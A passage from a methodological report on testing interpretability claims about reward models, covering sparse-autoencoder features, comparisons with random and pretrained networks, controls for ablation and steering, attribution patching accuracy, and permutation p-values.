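| TF-IDF, answer and structure cues removed | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| TF-IDF, both removed | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Length, finished reasoning block and boxed answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

On a separate held-out set, TF-IDF reached 0.75. The study concludes that the features mostly reflect whether a completion is finished. Of the high-reward completions, 99 per cent had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones. All the high-reward completions had closed their reasoning block, compared with 83 per cent of the low-reward ones.

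The table supports a broader conclusion better than this one. The result for the three structural cues has an uncertainty of 0.20, so they could be almost as good as the full text or little better than chance. TF-IDF was nearly as accurate without the answer and structure cues, so other words must also separate the groups. Those words might reflect the subject of the problem, because the study selected completions by reward without matching them by problem. One of the two features it interprets fires on mathematical terms such as "matrix" and "theta", which would fit a difference in subject.

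As a further control, the study ran a generic SAE, trained on ordinary text, on the same completions. Its full set of features gave a silhouette of 0.01. No feature passed the selection threshold, and the 50 that differed most between the groups gave only 0.02 after the same mapping. The 0.79 therefore depends on an SAE trained on these completions and doesn't arise from applying UMAP to just any dictionary.

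The control doesn't show that the reward mattered, because the two SAEs' training texts differ both in whether they were filtered by reward and in whether they were reasoning problems. Separating the two explanations would require an SAE trained by the same recipe on unfiltered completions, which the study leaves to future work. Its SAE results also come from single runs, so it is unclear how much the 0.79 would change with another seed.

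The generic features could also carry the information even if their silhouette is near zero. Suppose two groups differ by 1.41 standard deviations along one direction, enough for an AUROC of 0.84, and vary equally along 63 irrelevant ones. Their silhouette would be about 0.008. The study scored SAE features by silhouette and text by AUROC, so its results cannot show which separates the groups better, or whether the features add anything to the text. To answer both questions, one could fit one classifier to the text cues and another to the cues plus the SAE features, then compare their AUROC on held-out problems.

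### Do reward models reward length?

For actual reward models, the estimated effect of length depends on the method. Reber and colleagues compared ordinary averages with double rewrites on several leading 2024 models. The ordinary averages gave much larger effects for length, and the researchers suggested that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a verbose version of the correct one of about 477. An unbiased model should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often. All five models deviated significantly from this, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the verbose answers, while several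 newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer the shorter incorrect answer. Fein and colleagues link this penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length.

One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had a correlation of 0.267 between reward and length on a general benchmark. Alone, this suggests that the model favors long answers. The mathematics test suggests the opposite, but it used single rewrites, so the verbose answers may also differ from the short ones in clarity or tone. Length sensitivity seems common in reward models, but its sign seems to depend on the model and the texts. A length feature's effect therefore needs testing on the model in question.

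Evidence for a preference for formatting is more direct. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and looked for SAE features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. They then suppressed the top ten features in six reward models. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average on benchmark pairs where the worse answer had the better formatting, and fell by 5.1 points where the better answer did. One would expect both changes if these features carry part of the models' preference for formatting.

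### When the surface feature is the finding

If a surface baseline predicts the score as well as a feature does, there is no longer a reason to believe that the feature detects helpfulness. The feature may still raise the score, and it may be how the model rewards length or layout. That result is worth keeping for anyone who wants to know what an assistant trained with the model will learn.

A language model described one of Sun and colleagues' features as responding to "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but the element shared by the examples that activated it most was the pair of asterisks that marks bold text in Markdown. A count of bold markers would refute the description without casting doubt on the feature's role in the score.

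Surface cues can also be part of what people want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared human ratings of responses while controlling for the prompt and the model that wrote the response. Ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length and 1.93 points higher for each standard deviation increase in lists and headings. On one dataset in Movva and colleagues' study, Markdown-style formatting raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points with length held constant. A reward model that learned these patterns would be predicting its raters' judgments correctly, whether or not its developers wanted it to reward length and formatting. The same applies to the August 2026 study if its reward function gave credit for a finished, boxed answer.

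A text-only baseline counts against a feature's label only if it relies on shallower information than the label describes. TF-IDF should predict a refusal feature well because refusals contain words such as "sorry" and "cannot", but it is still reasonable to call it a refusal feature. The same result would be a problem for a label such as "recognises harmful requests", since those words also appear when a model refuses a harmless request. To defend that label, the analyst would need pairs with the same refusal wording that differ only in whether the request is harmful.

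## Compare with untrained and differently trained models

Model-level nulls keep the analysis the same but replace the reward model with one that lacks some or all of its training. They take the idea behind the parameter randomization test for saliency maps and apply it to features. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

| Comparison model | What it shares with the reward model | Question it answers |
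|---|---|---|
| Random token embeddings: a new random vector each time a word occurs | The architecture and trained layers | Does the analysis find features even when the input contains no words? |
| Weights at initialization | The architecture and the texts | Would a network that has learned nothing give similar results? |
| Re-randomized weights | The above, and the scale of each weight matrix | Would it do so with weights of realistic size? |
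| Re-randomized weights with trained embeddings | The above, and the learned word vectors | Is the information already in the word vectors? |
| The pretrained model before reward training | Everything the model learned earlier | Did reward training produce the result? |
| A reward model trained on other preferences | The above, and the reward training procedure | Do these particular preferences matter? |

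Making a random model takes seconds, but each random model needs its own SAE, because one trained on the real model won't fit the random model's activations. Features in one SAE have no natural counterparts in the other, so the analyst has to compare summary numbers, such as how much of the score difference the best ten features explain on held-out pairs.

### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the first four comparisons on ordinary language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on the trained version of each model and on the first four versions in the table. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, kept 32 active at once, and was trained on 100 million tokens.

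Heap and colleagues scored descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE much as Korznikov and colleagues did, except that the language model judged whether the feature fired on particular marked words. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves for the trained network and the three networks with random weights overlapped. The version with random token embeddings stayed near chance, so the scoring method doesn't give high scores to every description. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random weights. Networks with re-randomized weights resembled the trained ones more than networks at initialization did, probably because their weights had the right scale, so re-randomized weights are a better null than weights at initialization.

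Some descriptions of features in random networks would look like findings. A language model described one feature in layer 20 of a fully re-randomized model as nouns for individuals or entities with "authority over something". But the feature was responding to "Stark", as the three examples that activated it most were about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

Heap and colleagues could separate trained from random networks by measuring how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let p_t be the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most. The token entropy is

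H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to meanings that many words can express. In the networks with random weights, it was usually lower and did not rise.

The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model stood out for a group of features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions. High entropy alone is not a good sign, as the version with random token embeddings had it in every layer because its features followed no particular word. An analyst can compute both numbers for a reward model's top ten features. If all ten fire on single words, their descriptions are no evidence that the model learned anything, since a random network can have features that are just as easy to describe.

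### Why random networks have readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that random layers preserve structure already present in the text. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active features z with directions D, plus some noise ε. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W x = (W D) z + W ε

One explanation is that a random network keeps the same features active and changes only their directions, so an SAE can still find them. The other is that random networks make their inputs sparser, or even create sparse structure where there was none.

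Heap and colleagues tested both ideas on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at once. SAEs could describe these data with far fewer active features than they needed for Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The difference nearly disappeared after both passed through a small random network. A random network also made both word vectors and the matching noise easier to describe sparsely. These results support the second explanation, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in full-sized models.

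The first explanation probably accounts for the readable descriptions. A language model would find nothing meaningful to describe in sparse structure that a network created from noise, and the descriptions were near chance when the token embeddings were random. The model in that test had trained layers, though, so the result is only indirect evidence about random layers.

Some earlier results did distinguish trained models from random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained single-layer models from random ones. Random networks also scored relatively low in Heap and colleagues' smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because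 meaningful concepts in text tend to be rare, which suits an SAE, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

Chess concepts also depend on how several pieces relate to each other, and a random network isn't trained to represent those relationships. Reward models probably have both relational features like these and simpler ones. A random network should be a strong baseline for a feature that detects "sorry" and a weak one for a feature that detects a mistake in a proof.

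*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a clear difference. It searched the raw dimensions of three newer language models for features instead of training an SAE.

| Model | Score, random weights | Score, trained | Candidates above 0.75, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

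A second, unsupervised search of the random models found one feature among 600 candidates, and it fired on unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The study used only one random seed. Its results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues because the study required features to be semantically coherent, while a feature that follows a single word can have a high description score.

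Retraining the SAE with different seeds can also help distinguish a trained model from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a random GPT-2 could also have high description scores, but those features did not reappear with other seeds. A poorly trained SAE can fail this test on a trained model too. According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds is still within 1.5 per cent of that of random dictionaries.

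### One hundred random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turned the comparison with random networks into a formal test for probes. For each task, it made 100 randomized copies of a language model, trained linear probes on every layer of every copy, and checked whether the pretrained model's probes did better than the probes trained on the copies.

| Task | Model and what was random | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random copies |
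|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, all weights | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT, all weights | Highest accuracy in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M, all weights except the embeddings | R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings alone | Last layers significantly better |

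In the third task, R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. Earlier researchers took such results as signs that language models contain a map of the world. But the word vectors alone gave an R² of 0.45 before any layer processed them, and still gave 0.38 after passing through all the random layers. The pretrained layers improved on this only slightly. Their advantage by the end of the network was about 25 standard deviations, but the random copies varied so little that even a small improvement could produce that figure.

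The sentiment result is less strange than it looks. The probe used the average of all the token vectors in a text. If word w occurs n_w times among T tokens and has the random vector e_w, the average entering the first layer is

(1/T) Σ_w n_w e_w

plus a term for word positions. This is a compressed copy of the word counts, so a probe on it is much like the word-count classifiers that serve as surface baselines. A random BERT can recognise a bad review because "awful" has the same vector every time.

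Failing this null doesn't mean that the information is absent from the trained model. Suppose a property is a weighted sum of the input, y = v·x, and a random layer computes h = W x. A square matrix of continuous random numbers is almost certain to have an inverse, so

y = (W⁻ᵀ v)·h

and a linear probe with enough data can read the property perfectly from the random layer. If it can also read the property perfectly from the trained layer, the comparison is a tie, even though both models contain all of the information. Real layers lose some of it because they are not linear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats the quantity of interest as the pretrained model's gain over the random copies. A gain that is not significant could also be real but small, and in the sentiment task the gain did grow in the later layers.

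The distinction matters for reward models because a model can use information that it never had to learn to represent. If a feature for apologies fails the test, training did not make apologies easier to detect. But the reward head may still lower the score whenever the feature fires, and an ablation could show this.

### The checkpoint before reward training

A random network is too weak a baseline to show that an attribution reflects learned preferences. A reward model learns grammar, facts and writing styles before it learns preferences, so an attribution could beat a random network because of grammar alone. The pretrained model shares that earlier learning, so a difference from it is much better evidence of reward training. The comparison should use the exact checkpoint where reward training began. For Skywork's Llama model, this is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using the base version instead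 would count the effects of instruction tuning as learned preferences.

Reward models can inherit biases from the pretrained models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, such as "success", while models built on Gemma gave relatively high ranks to words about communion, such as "friends". The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in their word probabilities before any reward training.

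To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the preference data, they trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma checkpoints with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Training on about 100,000 pairs from another dataset removed most of the gap. In an exploratory test with Qwen, another model family, the gap remained even with that many pairs.

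The change during training can have the opposite sign from the final preference. The Llama reward model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma one did. Yet between step 1,000 and the end of training, the Llama model moved words such as "families" up and "accuracy" down, while the Gemma model moved "choice" up and "neighbors" down. This suggests that the preference data pushed the Llama model away from agency, so a positive effect of agency features on its final score may not show that human raters value agency. These results cover only one-word answers, so longer responses could behave differently, and the first saved checkpoint came after 1,000 steps.

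The starting checkpoint has no reward head, so how to compare it with the reward model depends on the attribution score. Preference contrast doesn't need a head, so the analyst can run one fixed dictionary on both models and count how often a feature favours the chosen response. Suppose the feature in the running example does so in 1,080 of 2,000 pairs in the reward model and 1,070 in the starting checkpoint. Both models are tested on the same pairs, so the difference comes only from pairs that changed. If 60 pairs moved towards the chosen response and 50 moved away, the net change of 10 is less than one standard deviation (√110, or about 10.5). The feature distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, but it did so about as well before reward training.

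For head alignment and feature contributions, the analyst can fit a head to the starting checkpoint's frozen activations using the real preferences, then compare it with coin-flip heads on the same activations. This avoids a problem with coin-flip heads on the finished reward model, where training may already have spread the backbone's activations along w_r. If the real head beats the coin-flip heads on a feature, the preferences favour that feature even without any change to the backbone. Reward training may then have taught the model to use a feature that the starting checkpoint already had.

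Another substitute for a reward is a ratio of probabilities. If π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that two language models give to a response y, then π₂ behaves like a version of π₁ trained on the reward

r(x, y) = β log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) + c(x)

where β is a constant and c(x) depends only on the prompt. Christian and colleagues used a weighted version, with Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward of 85,517 tokens and "Love" the second lowest. Two language models can therefore differ as if one had received reward training for a value, without either having a reward head.

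Comparing with the pretrained model can also correct claims about the SAE itself. Sun and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base Llama to reward models and found that reconstruction became much worse above layer 9. They suggest in the main text that reward training had changed those layers, but they report in the appendix that the same SAEs had nearly the same error and sparsity on base Llama. The poor reconstruction is therefore more likely to come from the SAEs or the upper layers in general than from reward training.

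### The same model with other preferences

A result that differs from the pretrained model could still be an effect of reward training on any preferences. Testing for this requires a second reward model with the same starting checkpoint, initial head and settings, but trained on different preferences. Christian and colleagues used two preference datasets with no overlap and found that the choice of dataset had little effect on the gap between Llama and Gemma. Their checkpoints are public, so an analyst can use them instead of training new models.

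Most public reward models are less suitable because their training histories overlap. Sun and colleagues found ten formatting features in one Skywork model and suppressed them in five other models built on Llama. All five became more accurate on pairs where the worse answer had better formatting. But two of the five started from Skywork reward models, so they are hardly independent. Base-RM, one of the other three, improved only from 51.0 to 52.3 per cent on those pairs. Tulu improved from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but its accuracy on pairs where the better answer had better formatting fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent.

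The features seem to exist throughout the Llama family, but the effect of removing them varies widely. Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and Sun and colleagues selected them without using the reward, so the same search on the pretrained Llama would probably find many of them too. If so, reward training would explain how strongly the score depends on formatting, but not why the model has formatting features.

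### Retraining the SAE moves its features

To find out which features reward training changed, an analyst might train one SAE on the starting checkpoint and another on the reward model, then match their features. But the two SAEs would differ even if the models were identical, because many features change with the random seed. Starting the second SAE from the first one's weights reduces this problem, but further training still changes the features.

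*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, measures this movement with a null step. It retrains the original SAE, with identical settings, on activations from the unchanged starting model. Any drift in the features must then come from retraining. For a reward model, the procedure would be:

1. Train an SAE on the starting checkpoint.
2. Continue training a copy of it on the reward model's activations.
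3. Continue training another copy on the starting checkpoint's activations, with the same texts, number of steps and settings.
4. Measure how far each feature direction moved in both copies, and repeat with several seeds.

Suppose the average cosine between a feature's old and new directions is 0.80 for the reward model and 0.81 for the null step. The drift, one minus the cosine, is then 0.20 for the reward model and 0.19 for the null step, so retraining alone reproduces 95 per cent of it. In one experiment, retraining alone reproduced 95.1 per cent of the drift in a set of SAEs at layer 18, or 91.3 per cent after a correction for dead features, which don't move. The experiment followed a small language model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not a reward model. All its fine-tuned SAEs came from the same series of model checkpoints, so another training run could give a different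 share.

Even if retraining accounts for a large share of the drift, the model may still have changed. If reward training accounts for 5 per cent of the drift and the rest is noise that differs between seeds, the shifts from two seeds will have an average cosine of 0.05. The model in the experiment has a width of 896, so a cosine of 0.05 is only 1.5 standard deviations for one feature, but it should be easy to see in the average over the SAE's 7,168 features. The null copies need the same calculation, because extra training could also move features consistently in one direction.

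Another solution is to keep the original SAEs instead of retraining them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model and kept the original model's SAEs fixed, so any change in a feature's activation on the same text had to come from the model. This often works reasonably well, since *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. But a fixed dictionary can't add a direction for something the model has learned, so that information ends up in the error term or spills into existing features. The analyst should therefore check whether the error term's contribution to the score, w_r·e, has grown.

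A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models, can add such directions but tends not to. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that crosscoder training favours shared features because they reduce the error on both models at once. A crosscoder could therefore miss the features that reward training created.

If the second SAE is trained on preference pairs instead of general text, the texts change along with the model. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe a way to separate the two effects. They fine-tune one dictionary in stages, changing either the texts or the model at each stage, and track how its features move. Adding a stage that changes neither would show how much of that movement comes from retraining alone.

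## Add controls to ablation and steering tests

Removing a feature (ablation) or adding more of it (steering) gives the most direct evidence for a claim such as "this feature raises the reward". But a change in score isn't enough to support the claim, because almost any large enough perturbation will change the score.

### Random pushes also move the output

Suppose the analyst adds a vector of length c in a random direction u to a middle-layer activation with d entries. If g is the gradient of the score at that layer and H the matrix of its second derivatives, the score changes by about

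Δr ≈ c (g·u) + (c²/2) uᵀHu

Over many random directions, the first term averages zero and has a standard deviation of c‖g‖/√d. The second term averages c² tr(H)/(2d), which is usually not zero, where tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries. Random pushes can therefore raise or lower the score on average, and this average shift quadruples when the push doubles in length.

Random directions can also cause large shifts in language models. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to make it less likely to agree with users' mistakes. The vector raised their measure of this behaviour by 4.23, while random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5 per cent as much. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength.

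Reversing the vector is a first check that takes little compute. The second-order term is the same for u and −u, so taking half the difference between their effects cancels it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the reversed vector gave −3.90, so half the difference is 4.07 and nearly all of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

That still leaves open whether other directions would do as well. Luo and colleagues tested 320 directions of each of three kinds:

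| Null directions | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the real effect | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Real contrast pairs with labels reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The third kind is the relabelling null for concept directions, and it has a weakness here. If δ_j is the difference in activation for pair j and v the direction of the real average, the cosine between a relabelled vector and the real one has a standard deviation of about

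A = rms(δ_j·v) / rms(‖δ_j‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels, so adding more pairs doesn't make the null vectors less similar to the real one. All four draws that beat the real vector had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Losing to near-copies of itself is weak evidence against a steering vector, so the analyst should report these cosines beside the p-value.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours in four language models and found that steering vectors built from contrasting texts also did substantially better than random and label-shuffled controls.

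### Matching the control to the edit

For an ablation, the equal-norm control subtracts f_i u instead of f_i d_i at the same positions. Removing the activation's own component along u would be a much weaker edit, because very little of the activation's length lies along a random direction.

Two vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled every vector to change the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. A reward model has no next-word probabilities, so the analyst could instead scale each vector to change the scores of unrelated responses by the same root-mean-square amount, then compare the effects on the responses that the claim is about. Covariance draws add another control because they follow directions in which the activations actually vary. The second row of the table shows how much harder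 such directions can be to beat, even at equal disturbance.

The next control is another feature from the same dictionary with a similar firing rate and activation size. Matching only the number of features is not enough, as an experiment on Gemma-2-9B illustrates. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16,384 SAE features by the absolute value of w·d_i, where w is the weight vector of a linear probe for truthfulness, and separately by the gradient of the model's own true-or-false answer. The first score has the same form as head alignment. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

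Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The first two results support the warning that alignment with a readout in a middle layer is a poor guide to causal effect. The result for random features is less informative because most of them are inactive on any given text. In the running example, a set of 16 random features contains on average 0.06 active ones per response, so removing the set would have no effect on about 94 per cent of responses.

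*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer control for features that respond to a single word. Each control feature's average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the single-word feature's. Removing the single-word features still lowered the model's preference for the word significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, across several language models and SAEs.

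Firing rates need matching too, and stricter matching excludes more features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) paired features by their percentile rank in firing frequency. When paired features could differ by at most five percentile points, the average difference between the groups fell from 0.72 standard deviations to 0.03, but only 55 per cent of the features could be paired. With a limit of 20 points, 86 per cent could be paired, and the difference was 0.17.

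The last control repeats the edit on responses where the feature is inactive. Ordinary ablation does nothing there because f_i is zero, so the analyst subtracts the feature's typical activation times d_i. If this lowers the score of a soup recipe as much as removing the feature lowers the score of an apology, the direction affects scores in general and the label "apology" explains little. The control is informative only below the last layer, where subtracting the same vector can change the scores of different responses by different amounts.

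*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* shows that the type of damage matters as well as its size. Suppressing three features related to philosophy and self-description made a small Qwen model fill some of its recipes and tyre-changing instructions with placeholder codes. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally and none of 360 for other sets of three features. The random directions still reduced the variety of words in the output by about a third.

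An analyst can notice such damage in a language model by reading its output. A reward model returns a plausible-looking number however badly the edit has disrupted it, so the analyst should also measure its accuracy on unrelated preference pairs. If accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the edit has damaged the model's scoring generally. These pairs should not be the ones used to choose the strength of the edit. Raj chose steering strengths that lowered scores on standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point, but only 37.5 per cent of them still had their effect and stayed within this limit on held-out data.

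### Checking attribution patching against real ablation

In the running example, 64 features are active on each of 4,000 responses, so ablating each one separately takes 256,000 runs. The faster gradient estimate from the start of this report, known as attribution patching, avoids these runs by treating the rest of the network as a straight line. For a change δ to an activation, which is −f_i d_i when the analyst removes a feature, the estimate and its error are

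estimate = ∇r·δ

error = ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes computing the second-order term, which takes about one extra backward pass, and dividing its size by the size of the estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

The estimate can be wrong even when the ratio is low, because the method assumes a smooth network. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, the backup for feature B, max(0, 2.8 − 0.5b), is off on the chosen response, where b is 6. The gradient there is 0.5, so the estimated effect of removing B is −3.0, while the true effect is −0.2. The second derivative there is zero, so the ratio is zero and the estimate looks reliable. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version recomputes the gradient along the way. With five steps it gives −0.6, because the backup switches on after the first step.

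The accuracy of these estimates varies greatly between models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in real patching effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.972 and 0.097 between estimated and real effects in two models that control robots. *AtP* (2024) traced many missed effects to saturated attention, where the gradient is close to zero even though a large change would matter. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing layer normalization, another suspected cause of error, from GPT-2 hardly improved the estimates.

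The analyst therefore has to check the estimates on the reward model being studied. Running all 64 real ablations on 50 responses takes 3,200 runs, and gives both a rank correlation and the share of effects with the correct sign. If that takes too much compute, the analyst can test a sample of features, which should include some with small estimates because checking only the largest can't reveal missed effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that errors on one prompt often share a sign. Its method measures a sample spread across large and small estimates, shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the remaining measurements on the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using every measurement on the largest estimates.

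### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf compared attributions with interventions in Skywork and ArmoRM for 64 components, the attention block and the MLP (a block that processes each token separately) in each of 32 layers. The attribution was the dot product of a component's output with w_r. Unlike attribution patching, this ignores what later layers do with the output. For the intervention, Nadaf replaced a component's output on the chosen response with its output on the rejected one and measured the change in score. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute values of the attributions and the score changes, for one preference pair per category.

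| Category | Skywork | p-value | ArmoRM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | 0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, with the final one highest at 5.60. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention block, at 6.09. On the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle layers had the largest patching effects.

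Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths can compensate for the loss of a late MLP but nothing downstream can repair damage to an early layer. This explanation is plausible for most components, but it cannot account for the final MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it.

Another possible explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies outputs position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected response is shorter, the chosen response's last token keeps its own output. The head reads only that token, so patching the final MLP has no effect, however much that MLP contributes to the score. Patching early components can still change the score because later attention blocks carry the changes to the last token.

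The large early effects also need a control. The change of 30.31 is almost five times the average score difference of 6.4 between chosen and rejected responses in that category. Swapping the first MLP's output gives later layers information about the wrong words, which may disrupt the model whether or not those words come from a worse response. Copying the output from an unrelated response of the same length would show how much of the effect is disruption.

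Late layers can have a larger effect on the output than early layers. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that removing single-word features from late layers changed the model's preference for the word 13 to 30 times as much as removing them from early layers. Early removals disrupted the layers in between more than late removals did.

The p-values are too small because they treat the 64 components as independent. Neighbouring layers often carry similar information, so their attributions and patching effects tend to be similar too, as with neighbouring regions in smooth brain maps. If neighbouring values have a correlation of ρ₁ in one list and ρ₂ in the other, a standard approximation for the effective number of components is

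n_eff = n (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

With both correlations at 0.7, the 64 components are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. The p-value for Skywork's helpfulness pair rises from 0.0002 to about 0.04, and the p-values for the other two results that had been significant rise to 0.2 or more.

Even a corrected p-value would describe only one pair of responses. Nadaf acknowledges this limit and treats the individual correlations as point estimates. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, so 100 pairs would take about 50 hours on one processor. The analyst could then compute one correlation per pair and test whether the average differs from zero, without assuming that layers are independent. The current result is a good reason not to treat attributions as causal effects, but it is weak evidence that the two are negatively related in reward models.

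### Removing one direction does not remove the information

A small ablation effect is also easy to misread. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A linear probe could read the answer from a layer's activations. Jiang deleted the direction the probe used, then trained a new probe on what remained. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion in one model, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another.

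Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the first probe reads the first entry, deleting that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The deletion makes the model's performance collapse if its later layers use the first entry, but has no effect if they use the second. The information remains in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs it. Similarly, if removing an apology feature barely changes a reward model's score, other features may still give the later layers evidence of the apology. The result measures how much the score depends on that one feature while everything else stays in place.

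Jiang tested whether a model needs the information by repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction, and aimed to continue until new probes did no better than chance. Jiang then ran the model without any of those directions. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set removed 78 to 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9 per cent.

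The random comparison is essential because deleting many dimensions does damage whichever ones are chosen. On a third task, involving nested brackets, the procedure deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions without reducing performance to chance. Deleting 100 random dimensions lowered performance by 31 to 64 per cent.

These were mostly tiny models, and nobody has reported the test on a reward model. An analyst could run it on one by training the probes to detect apologies and testing them on new responses. In one of Jiang's runs, new probes were close to chance after 23 deletions, yet the model still solved the task, which is evidence against necessity. The equivalent for a reward model would be that no linear probe can detect apologies in the edited layer, but the scores of responses with and without apologies still differ as much as before.

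## Turn null draws into a verdict

Each null draw produces one number. An analyst with a hundred of them still has to decide whether the real result stands out enough to count as a finding. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the claim, the test statistic and the main null before looking at the results.
2. Run the whole analysis on every null draw, including the search for the best features.
3. Count the draws that do at least as well as the real data, and convert the count into a p-value.
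4. Report how far the real result exceeds a typical draw.
5. Measure the effect again on preference pairs that played no part in choosing the features.

Skipping the first step gives the analyst extra chances to get a significant result. Someone who tries four unrelated statistics on pure noise has a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Trying all four is legitimate only if the analyst also computes all four on each null draw and keeps the best.

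### Why the p-value adds one

If B is the number of null draws and b the number whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

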